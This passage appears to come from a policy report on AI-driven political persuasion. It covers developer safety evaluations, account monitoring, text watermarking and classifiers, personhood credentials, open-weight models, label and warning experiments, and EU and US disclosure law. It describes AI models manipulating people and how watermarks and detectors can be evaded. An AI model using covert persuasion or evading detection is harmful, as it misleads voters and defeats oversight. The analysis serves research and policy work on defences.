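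The framework also allows Google DeepMind to consider what other public models can do. If a rival's model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards, releasing another adds little risk. This reasoning is sensible for one company, but if every company follows it, the least careful one sets the standard for the rest. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

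Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) still has a chapter on harmful manipulation, including a part on independent outside testing. Its chapters on how well safeguards against misuse work cover cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, but not manipulation.

xAI also assesses harmful manipulation, but with a word game. One model tries to get another to say a codeword within 15 turns without using the word itself, and loses if the other model guesses it. Grok 4.20 won 8% of its games against Grok 3 Mini, compared with 13% for Grok 4. xAI calls the test particularly simple and concludes from the poor score that the model poses no significant risk through advanced persuasion.

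That conclusion is hard to accept, because a model with a low score in the game could still have a large effect on people. Tricking a small model into saying a word has little in common with changing a person's mind about immigration, and Grok 4.20 was one of the systems that together out-persuaded the champion debaters.

### Monitoring accounts

A developer who can see an account's whole history has much better evidence of what the user is doing than a model that sees one request. A student might ask for one or two essays on the death penalty. LKM Company, the French advertising agency, produced thousands of articles, some of which slanted the same story in opposite directions. The pattern across the articles proved what the company was doing, which no single article would have done.

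Platforms can see where a text appears but not who generated it. Goldstein and colleagues noted that a social media company would find it hard to tell whether a campaign uses a language model unless the developer helps trace the text. They also predicted that campaigns would become harder to discover, because investigators had often found them through identical posts and a model can word each post differently.

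Monitoring can interrupt an operation without ending it. When ChatGPT refused to help plan the campaign against Sanae Takaichi, the campaign went ahead without it. The number of operations that monitoring misses is unknown.

Detectors also flag honest users, and because propagandists are rare, most flags can be wrong. Suppose a service has 10 million users, of whom 500 work for covert operations. An automatic detector finds 90% of them and wrongly flags one honest user in 1,000. It will flag 450 operators and about 10,000 other people, so roughly 96% of the flags are mistakes. A company therefore needs human investigators to check flags before it closes accounts, and a way for users to appeal, which OpenAI offers.

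All users lose some privacy, since the company or its software examines what they write. The risk is greatest for people whose legitimate work resembles an influence operation. An exiled journalist who translates articles into five languages and posts them under several pseudonyms could look much like a hired propagandist. Verifying users' identities would make bans harder to evade, but it would also create a record of who that journalist is.

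### Watermarks in text

A text watermark is a pattern in the choice of words that readers do not notice but a program can measure. Kirchenbauer and colleagues described a simple method in 2023:

1. Before each new word, the program combines the previous word with a secret key and uses the result to divide the vocabulary at random into a green half and a red half.
2. It makes the green words somewhat more likely, then picks a word in the usual way.
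3. Later, somebody who has the key repeats the division for every word in a text and counts the green ones.

Here is an invented example for the word after "The death penalty is", in which the program doubles the weight of green words.

| Next word | List | Probability without the mark | With the mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| unjust | green | 30% | 40% |
| wrong | red | 30% | 20% |
| cruel | green | 20% | 27% |
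| barbaric | red | 20% | 13% |

The chance of a green word rises from 50% to 67%, and any of the four words still makes a good sentence. One green word means nothing, because a human writer who has never heard of the key will also use green words about half the time. The evidence comes from many words together:

z = (g − n ÷ 2) ÷ (√n ÷ 2)

where n is the number of words, g is the number of green ones, and z measures how far the count lies above what chance would usually give. If 70 of 100 words are green, z is (70 − 50) ÷ 5 = 4. An unmarked text would reach 70 or more only about once in 25,000 times.

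In a 20-word post, 14 green words are also 70%, but chance alone would produce at least that many in about one post in 17. A watermark can therefore identify an article with great confidence but is of little use for a short post. It is also weaker in passages such as quotations and names, where favouring a green word would introduce a mistake.

Google watermarks Gemini's text with a related method, SynthID-Text. In 2024 it reported a test on nearly 20 million responses in which users rated watermarked and unwatermarked answers about equally, so a watermark doesn't have to make the writing worse.

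Even a reliable watermark only shows that a particular developer's model produced the text. It marks a student's essay and a piece of propaganda in the same way. A missing watermark isn't evidence that a person wrote the text, since it may come from a model that doesn't add one.

How much a watermark harms legitimate writers depends on how others treat it. In 2024, OpenAI said it was cautious about releasing its text watermark partly because it might stigmatize people who use AI to write in a second language. A watermark doesn't identify the user if all accounts share one key, but a company that gave each account its own key could trace an anonymous pamphlet to the person who requested it.

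### Classifiers for machine text

A classifier looks for typical features of machine writing and works without help from the language model's developer. Early classifiers performed poorly. OpenAI's classifier, released in January 2023, recognised 26% of machine-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human-written ones.

If a legislator received 1,000 letters about the death penalty, 100 of them machine-written, OpenAI's detector would correctly flag 26 and wrongly flag 81. About three-quarters of the flagged letters would therefore have been written by people. OpenAI withdrew the tool in 2023, after six months. The same year, Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors misclassified 61% of the essays as machine-written.

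These figures are now out of date. In 2025, Jabarian and Imas found that the best commercial detector they tested made almost no mistakes on longer passages, although other detectors did much worse. With a 1% error rate in both directions, the legislator would get 99 correct flags and 9 false ones. That might be accurate enough to start an investigation, but if her office threw away every flagged letter, it would wrongly discard letters from nine constituents.

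Even a perfect classifier of machine-written text would not show an elected official what her constituents think. A woman who opposes executions and asks a chatbot to tidy up her letter is expressing her own opinion, while a man paid to write fifty letters under different names is not, even if he types every word. Discarding all machine-written text would exclude her letter and keep his. It would mainly harm people who find formal writing difficult.

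Goldstein and colleagues suggest that institutions that rely on public comments reduce their exposure to misleading AI content. One way is to give less weight to the number of letters and more to a survey of randomly chosen residents, because an influence operation can inflate the number of letters but can't add people to the survey sample.

### Proof that an account belongs to a person

A platform can check the account instead of the text, and the familiar methods are phone numbers and identity documents. Goldstein and colleagues list "proof of personhood", which requires posters to be real people but does not require them to give their names.

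In 2024, Adler and colleagues proposed personhood credentials. An issuer, such as a government office, checks that someone is a real person and has not already received a credential. The person's phone can then prove to a website that it holds a valid credential without showing which one. Each person has only one pseudonym per website, so they can't open a hundred accounts there. The pseudonym is different on each website, so two websites can't use it to match their records.

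Requiring a different person's credential for each account would directly address attempts to fake public agreement. The Turkish company that built software for about 1,000 fake X accounts would have needed the credentials of about 1,000 people. The requirement would do little about machine-written text posted by real people with large followings.

A credential check can wrongly admit an operator who has several credentials or exclude a real person who has none. If 3% of a platform's 10 million honest users could not complete the check, 300,000 people would lose the right to post. They would disproportionately be people without documents or a suitable phone.

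The effect on anonymous speech depends on how accounts are verified. If a platform keeps copies of passports, a court, a government or a thief could obtain them. Personhood credentials remove the need for the platform to keep these copies, but people still have to trust the issuer, and a dissident may not want to ask the government for permission to speak anonymously. A platform could reduce the harm by making the check optional and showing readers which accounts have passed it, although unverified accounts might then lose most of their audience.

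### Models that anyone can run

Most of these safeguards depend on a company controlling the user's access to the model. With an open-weight model, the user downloads the parameters and runs them on a private computer.

| Safeguard | Model on a company's service | Open-weight model on a private computer |
|---|---|---|
| Usage rules | the company can close the account | the developer has only its licence terms |
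| Refusals | the company controls the training | the user can retrain the model |
| Account monitoring | the company can examine requests | the developer has no requests to examine |
| Watermark | the company adds it | the user decides whether to add it |
| Text classifier | works on the published text | works on the published text |
| Proof of personhood | works on the account | works on the account |

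Only the safeguards in the last two rows offer much protection against an operation like CopyCop, which probably uses altered versions of Llama 3. A classifier may also make more mistakes on text from a model it wasn't trained to detect.

An early case showed that a ban may achieve little when other models are available. In January 2024, OpenAI banned the start-up Delphi, which had built a chatbot imitating the presidential candidate Dean Phillips for a political group that supported him. The group planned to try again with an open-source alternative, according to *OpenAI banned a political chatbot developer in its first election misinformation action*.

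*How do AI models persuade*, the UK AI Security Institute's article on the *Levers* experiments, highlights a small open-weight model that became as persuasive as much larger ones. This makes open-weight models a bigger problem, because few people have the hardware to run the largest ones. The method needed GPT-4o to score the replies, but restricting the largest models still will not keep persuasive ones out of reach for long.

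Developers can test an open-weight model for persuasion and decide not to release it, but once they release it, they cannot recall the copies. Google DeepMind writes that some of its protections will benefit society only if all relevant developers provide similar ones. A single capable open-weight release is enough to break that condition.

A rule against open-weight releases would also hinder research on how models persuade, much of which depends on retraining them to see what changes. Open-weight models also protect legitimate writers from the monitoring that catches propagandists. Someone who campaigns against the death penalty in a country that carries out executions may have good reason to want a model whose requests no company can read.

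## Labels, warnings and laws

Safeguards in models and accounts are meant to stop a propagandist before anyone reads the text, whereas labels and warnings inform the reader without changing the text. A label gives the text's origin, for example "written by AI". A warning about intent adds that somebody may be using AI to change the reader's mind. In experiments so far, warnings have reduced persuasion more than labels have, but the new laws mostly require labels.

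### Telling readers that a machine wrote the text

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment from July 2024 with 1,601 Americans. Each read a message written by GPT-4o that argued for a policy on geoengineering, drug imports, pay for college athletes or the liability of social media platforms. The researchers randomly told some readers that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. Everyone assigned the same policy read the same text.

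Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.74 points on a 0–100 scale. Every group read a message, so this is a raw change, not a difference from a group that read nothing, but the comparison between labels is randomised.

| Comparison | Difference in opinion change | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI label against no label | +0.11 points | −1.73 to 1.96 |
| AI label against human label | −1.04 points | −2.89 to 0.80 |

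Neither difference is distinguishable from zero. Disbelief can't explain this, since 94.6% of the people who saw the AI label believed it. The labels also made no clear difference to how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it. Older readers were an exception to the overall result on persuasion: the message persuaded them about 3 points less with the AI label than with the human one.

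The comparison between an AI label and no label matters most for policy, because most proposals would leave human writing unlabeled. The interval for this comparison is consistent with an AI label reducing the average change by up to 1.73 points, or about 18%. Of the people who saw no label, 31% had already guessed that a machine wrote the message, so they would have learned nothing new from a label.

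One explanation is that the reasons in an argument don't depend on who wrote it. A reader who sees a list of innocent people sentenced to death can check the cases, whoever compiled the list. Gallegos and colleagues suggest that logical, fact-based writing is credible whatever its source, and they had GPT-4o write in that style. A label should weaken a personal story more, because the story relies on its author's experience.

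The experiment also labeled the model an expert, which is more flattering than the plain "AI-generated" label that a law would probably require.

Earlier research was less uniform. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when a label attributed them to an AI instead of a human. It also reports that people disliked vaccine messages labelled as coming from an AI instead of a health authority. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, found that labels made content seem less accurate but otherwise had limited effects. These results can all be right, because a text can still persuade a reader who thinks less of it.

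### Warning people about the motive

Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a warning on 3,208 Americans who were about to talk with a language model. The warning was that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may present only one side of an issue. The control group saw no warning.

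In the first experiment, GPT-4.1 generated arguments about housing policy, using either facts or emotional appeals. The outcome measure combined participants' answers to four opinion questions with their choice of which of two organisations should get a $100 donation. In the second experiment, Grok 4.5 generated arguments about one of fifteen political questions. Some participants also learned which answer the model was instructed to argue for.

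| Warning | Reduction in opinion change | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| General warning, housing | 1.81 points | 0.74 to 2.89 |
| General warning, fifteen questions | 3.23 points | −0.04 to 6.51 |
| General warning plus the model's direction | 3.50 points | 0.06 to 6.93 |

Orchinik and Rand pooled the results and estimated that warnings cut opinion change by 48.1% (interval 36.8% to 59.5%). Naming the direction in the warning added no clear benefit, although the second experiment was too small to rule out a moderate one. General trust in generative AI fell by 0.83 points out of 100, which could be chance.

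The estimate of "about half" is less certain than its interval suggests. The pooled reduction was 2.06 points and the average change without a warning was 8.42 points, which would make the reduction only 24%. That isn't a proper estimate either, because the two averages weight the experiments differently, but it shows how much the percentage depends on the pooling method.

The true reduction could also be larger. The models nearly always argued against the participant's starting position, so some of the raw change was probably regression to the mean. A warning can't prevent this shift, so it may have removed a larger share of the real persuasion. On the other hand, people who have just read a warning about manipulation may not want to admit that the model changed their mind.

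The warning probably worked because people who recognise an attempt to persuade them start looking for weaknesses in the argument. They can still be persuaded, though. In the election experiments by Lin and colleagues, opposition voters in Canada and Poland moved by about 10 points even though participants knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them.

None of these experiments compared a label directly with a warning. Gallegos and colleagues used fixed messages, while Orchinik and Rand used conversations, so the format could account for part of the difference in their results.

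### When the machine is right

A warning could also make people reject accurate information. DiGiuseppe and Robison ran an experiment on 2,144 Americans between December 2025 and January 2026. Each participant held at least one of six economic beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as the belief that every job an immigrant takes leaves one fewer for citizens. The researchers instructed GPT-4.1 to talk each participant out of such a belief in three rounds of messages, without inventing evidence.

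| What participants saw first | Fall in agreement with the belief (0–4 scale) | Loss of persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.20 | – |
| A notice that AI can be biased in general | no clear difference from nothing | – |
| A message that ChatGPT's training data favour the other party | 0.93 | 23% |
| The same message, plus the OpenAI chief executive's political links and a photograph | 0.86 | 28% |

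With no message, 34.4% of participants abandoned the belief completely, compared with 22.1% after the strongest message. People who saw that message stayed engaged, writing more and arguing back more.

The strongest message used only true facts and authentic photographs. Republicans read that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had donated to Democrats, and Democrats read that he had given $1 million to Donald Trump's inaugural fund. A politician who wants supporters to keep a false belief could use the same method without lying. The message also slightly lowered trust in AI chatbots generally, while the warning from Orchinik and Rand had no detectable effect on that trust.

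The general notice about bias had no effect here, but the general warning in the other study had a large one. The wording may explain this, though the two studies also differed in their subjects. The notice called AI systems helpful tools and described bias as a flaw that can remain despite the designers' efforts, while the warning mentioned manipulation. People may tolerate a machine's mistakes more easily than somebody's use of the machine against them.

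Whether a warning does more good than harm depends on what people use chatbots for. If it weakens misleading and accurate conversations equally, it is worthwhile only when

p × harm of a misleading conversation > (1 − p) × benefit of an accurate one

where p is the share of conversations that mislead. If one in ten does, a misleading conversation has to do more than nine times as much harm as an accurate one does good.

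A better warning would help people resist weak arguments while still accepting sound ones. Orchinik and Rand name this as a task for future research. Labels may instead make people less discerning. The Debrief reports an experiment in which disclosing AI involvement made correct information seem less credible and misinformation seem more credible.

### From the experiment to daily use

Both studies screened out people who weren't paying attention and showed participants these warnings immediately before a single conversation. Someone who uses a chatbot every day would see the same banner hundreds of times and probably stop reading it. Neither study tested whether a warning still works in the tenth conversation or a month later.

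A covert operator won't show readers a warning, but a chatbot company could. The company can see the standing instructions that a business customer gives the model, so it could in principle show the warning only when those instructions call for persuasion. Most accurate conversations would then carry no warning. If propaganda comes from a model on somebody's private computer, the warning would have to come from a social media platform, or from a school years before the reader sees it.

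### What the laws cover

Legislators have mostly chosen disclosure. The table gives the main European and American rules and the dates from which they apply.

| Rule | Does it cover written argument? | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, ban on manipulation (2 February 2025) | yes, if it is manipulative and likely to cause significant harm | developers and users of AI systems |
| EU AI Act, chatbot disclosure (2 August 2026) | yes, in conversations | the system's provider |
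| EU AI Act, machine-readable marks (2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for older systems) | yes | the system's provider |
| EU AI Act, visible labels (2 August 2026) | yes, if published on a matter of public interest without human review | whoever uses the system professionally |
| EU political advertising regulation (10 October 2025) | yes, whoever or whatever wrote it | sponsors, advertising firms and publishers |
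| California bot law (1 July 2019) | yes, from automated accounts | whoever runs the bot |
| State laws on election deepfakes (various dates) | rarely | varies by state |

### The European ban on manipulation

Article 5 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban covers a technique only if it impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. All of Article 5's prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices*.

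The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the Act can prohibit manipulation even if nobody intended it. This avoids having to decide what a machine intends.

The harm condition excludes most political persuasion. Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* lists physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, with severity, scale and reversibility as factors in assessing it. A chatbot that shames a murdered woman's brother into supporting executions might meet the condition by distressing him, but his new opinion would probably not count as harm, however unfairly the chatbot had produced it.

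The European Commission's guidelines on the ban also exclude "lawful persuasion" from it. DLA Piper (2025) summarises this as presenting arguments that appeal to reason and emotion while explaining the system's objectives and functioning. A campaign chatbot that states its purpose would fit this description. One that poses as an activist would not, but Article 5 would ban it only if it also met all the other conditions. Tailoring alone does not trigger the ban either, since the guidelines describe personalised advertising as "not inherently manipulative", according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*.

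### European disclosure duties

Article 50 of the AI Act contains the disclosure rules. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain them in detail, although only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of the rules.

Providers must design chatbots, including social media bots, so that people learn they are dealing with an AI by the time the conversation starts. Mentioning it in the terms of service or calling the bot an "assistant" is not enough. An AI agent must also disclose whom it is acting for, which brings the rule closer to a warning about motive. The duty doesn't apply when a person properly reviews and sends each reply, so a campaign volunteer who does this with replies drafted by a model doesn't have to mention the model.

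Systems built solely for scientific research are exempt from this duty. The guidelines give the example of a study that tests whether people can tell a machine from a human in conversation. An experiment like the one on r/changemyview might therefore be exempt, but research ethics and the forum's rules would still apply.

**Published text.** Anyone who uses AI professionally to generate text that informs the public on matters of public interest must label it visibly. "Informing" includes communicating opinions, and matters of public interest include politics and the administration of justice, so the rule covers a machine-written article against the death penalty. It doesn't cover a message to a small private group, because the text must be open to a fairly large number of unrelated readers. A letter that a model writes separately for each voter may also be exempt, because private correspondence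 does not count as published.

A publisher can leave out the label if someone with relevant knowledge has reviewed the substance, including the facts, and a named person or organisation takes editorial responsibility. Checking the spelling is not enough. A newspaper can easily meet these conditions. To qualify for the exemption, LKM Company, which ran 70 fake news sites, would have had to check the facts in thousands of slanted articles and publish the contact details of whoever was responsible for them.

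People who use AI for purely personal purposes do not have to label its output. Someone can therefore post machine-written arguments out of conviction without a label, but a firm paid to post the same arguments must label them. Article 50 does not require platforms that only carry other people's text to label it. The EU's separate Digital Services Act lists marking deceptive images, audio and video, but not text, among the measures very large platforms can take.

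Providers must also mark generated text so that software can detect it. Watermarking is one way to do this. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) reports that systems on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Anthropic set out in August how it would mark Claude's text.

The marking duty also covers open-source systems, but it applies only to finished systems, not to a model on its own. A developer can therefore release an open-weight model that produces unmarked text, although the European Commission encourages developers to build marking in.

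The fine for breaking the Article 50 rules can reach €15 million or, for a company, 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts.

### Political advertising in the EU

The EU's regulation on political advertising, Regulation 2024/900, covers paid messages and organised campaigns in any medium that aim to influence an election, a referendum or a law, regardless of who or what wrote them. Each advertisement must carry a label that identifies it as political and names the sponsor, with further details about the money and any targeting. Advertisers must disclose whether they used AI to target the message, but this regulation does not require them to disclose that AI wrote it.

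A label naming a text's sponsor may be more useful to readers than one identifying the text as AI-written. Unlike "written by AI", the label "Paid for by a prison construction company" gives readers a reason to examine an argument for longer prison sentences more closely. However, the experiments on labels and warnings did not test sponsors' names.

The regulation also restricts tailoring. Online advertisers may target people only with personal data those people provided and explicitly agreed to have used for political advertising, and may not build profiles from sensitive data such as political opinions or religion. In the three months before an election or referendum, advertising firms may not work for sponsors from outside the EU. Google and Meta stopped selling political advertisements in the EU in autumn 2025 rather than comply, which removed a legal way for campaigns that operate openly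 to reach voters.

### American state rules

The United States has no federal labelling law for machine-written text. Members of Congress introduced the AI Labeling Act and the AI Disclosure Act in 2023, but neither passed, according to Stanford HAI's *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness*.

California's bot law prohibits using a bot to mislead people online about its artificial identity in order to deceive them and influence their vote. A bot that clearly identifies itself is legal. The law covers written messages, but only from bots, which it defines as accounts that run with little or no human involvement. Someone who pastes generated arguments into an ordinary account is not using a bot. The law's political part concerns votes in elections, so it would not cover a campaign to persuade legislators to abolish the death penalty. It may not apply to campaigns' text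 messages either, because it defines "online" in terms of public websites and applications.

More than half of US states have laws on AI in election messages, but these mainly concern deepfakes, meaning realistic fabricated images, audio or video. Texas's 2019 law covers only video, while Washington's 2023 law covers images, audio and video of candidates. New York's definition also includes text, but only if it convincingly depicts something that did not happen. Many of these laws would cover a fabricated recording of a candidate promising to bring back hanging, but they would not cover a persuasive machine-written essay against the candidate.

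### Covert operators abroad

Several of these rules formally apply to foreign operators. The European Commission considers Article 50's labelling duty binding on users outside the EU if they foresee that the text will circulate in the EU, and California's law protects people in California wherever the bot's owner lives. But an operation that aims to hide its origin will ignore these duties, and courts usually cannot reach its staff. In 2018 the United States charged 13 Russians over the work of the Internet Research Agency, but they were in Russia.

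Governments can still take legal action against the infrastructure and contractors an operation uses inside their country. In September 2024, American authorities seized 32 web domains belonging to the Russian campaign known as Doppelganger. A disclosure rule can give regulators another reason to act against local contractors such as LKM, even when nobody can prove who paid them.

Labels could also help covert operators, because if honest publishers label their machine-written text, readers may come to assume that a person wrote any text without a label. Kovalchuk (2026), in *Can the EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules Strengthen Democratic Resilience?*, argues that the Act's new duties can improve transparency and accountability but cannot by themselves deal with foreign interference and internal division.

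### The free speech objection

Free speech law protects political argument more strongly than any other kind of speech, and an argument is still political when a machine writes it. A law against highly persuasive text would punish people for arguing well. It would also keep those arguments from readers, who have their own interest in seeing them. An activist who writes poorly may need a model to write a readable case against the death penalty.

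Supporters of disclosure rules usually argue that they burden speech less than a ban, because every argument remains available. The US Supreme Court accepted this reasoning in *Citizens United* in 2010, when it struck down limits on companies' political spending but upheld disclosure rules on the ground that they don't prevent anyone from speaking.

Disclosure rules can still burden speech heavily. In 1995 the US Supreme Court struck down Ohio's ban on anonymous campaign leaflets, in a case about a woman who had handed out unsigned leaflets against a school tax. That decision is less of a problem for a rule requiring a "written by AI" label, which leaves the author anonymous, than for a rule requiring the sponsor's name.

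The size of a label also matters. A 2024 California law against deceptive election deepfakes allowed parody if it carried a label, but for one creator's videos the required lettering would have filled the whole screen. A federal judge blocked most of the law in October 2024 and struck it down in August 2025.

European law also weighs expression against harm, but it leaves more room for bans. In July 2026 the EU prohibited AI systems for making sexual images of real people without their consent. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) describes the ban as a justified interference with free expression, partly because it covers only realistic images of identifiable people. Legislators would struggle to define harmful political persuasion as narrowly, because the harm depends on how people use the text.

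The argument for disclosure is strongest for short factual labels, but these seem to do little to reduce persuasion. A warning about manipulation appears to work better, but a law requiring campaigns to print one would force them to cast doubt on their own messages. American courts are more willing to accept laws that compel statements of plain fact, but they have done so mainly in cases about commercial advertising. This problem does not arise when a school or chatbot company chooses to give the warning in its own name.
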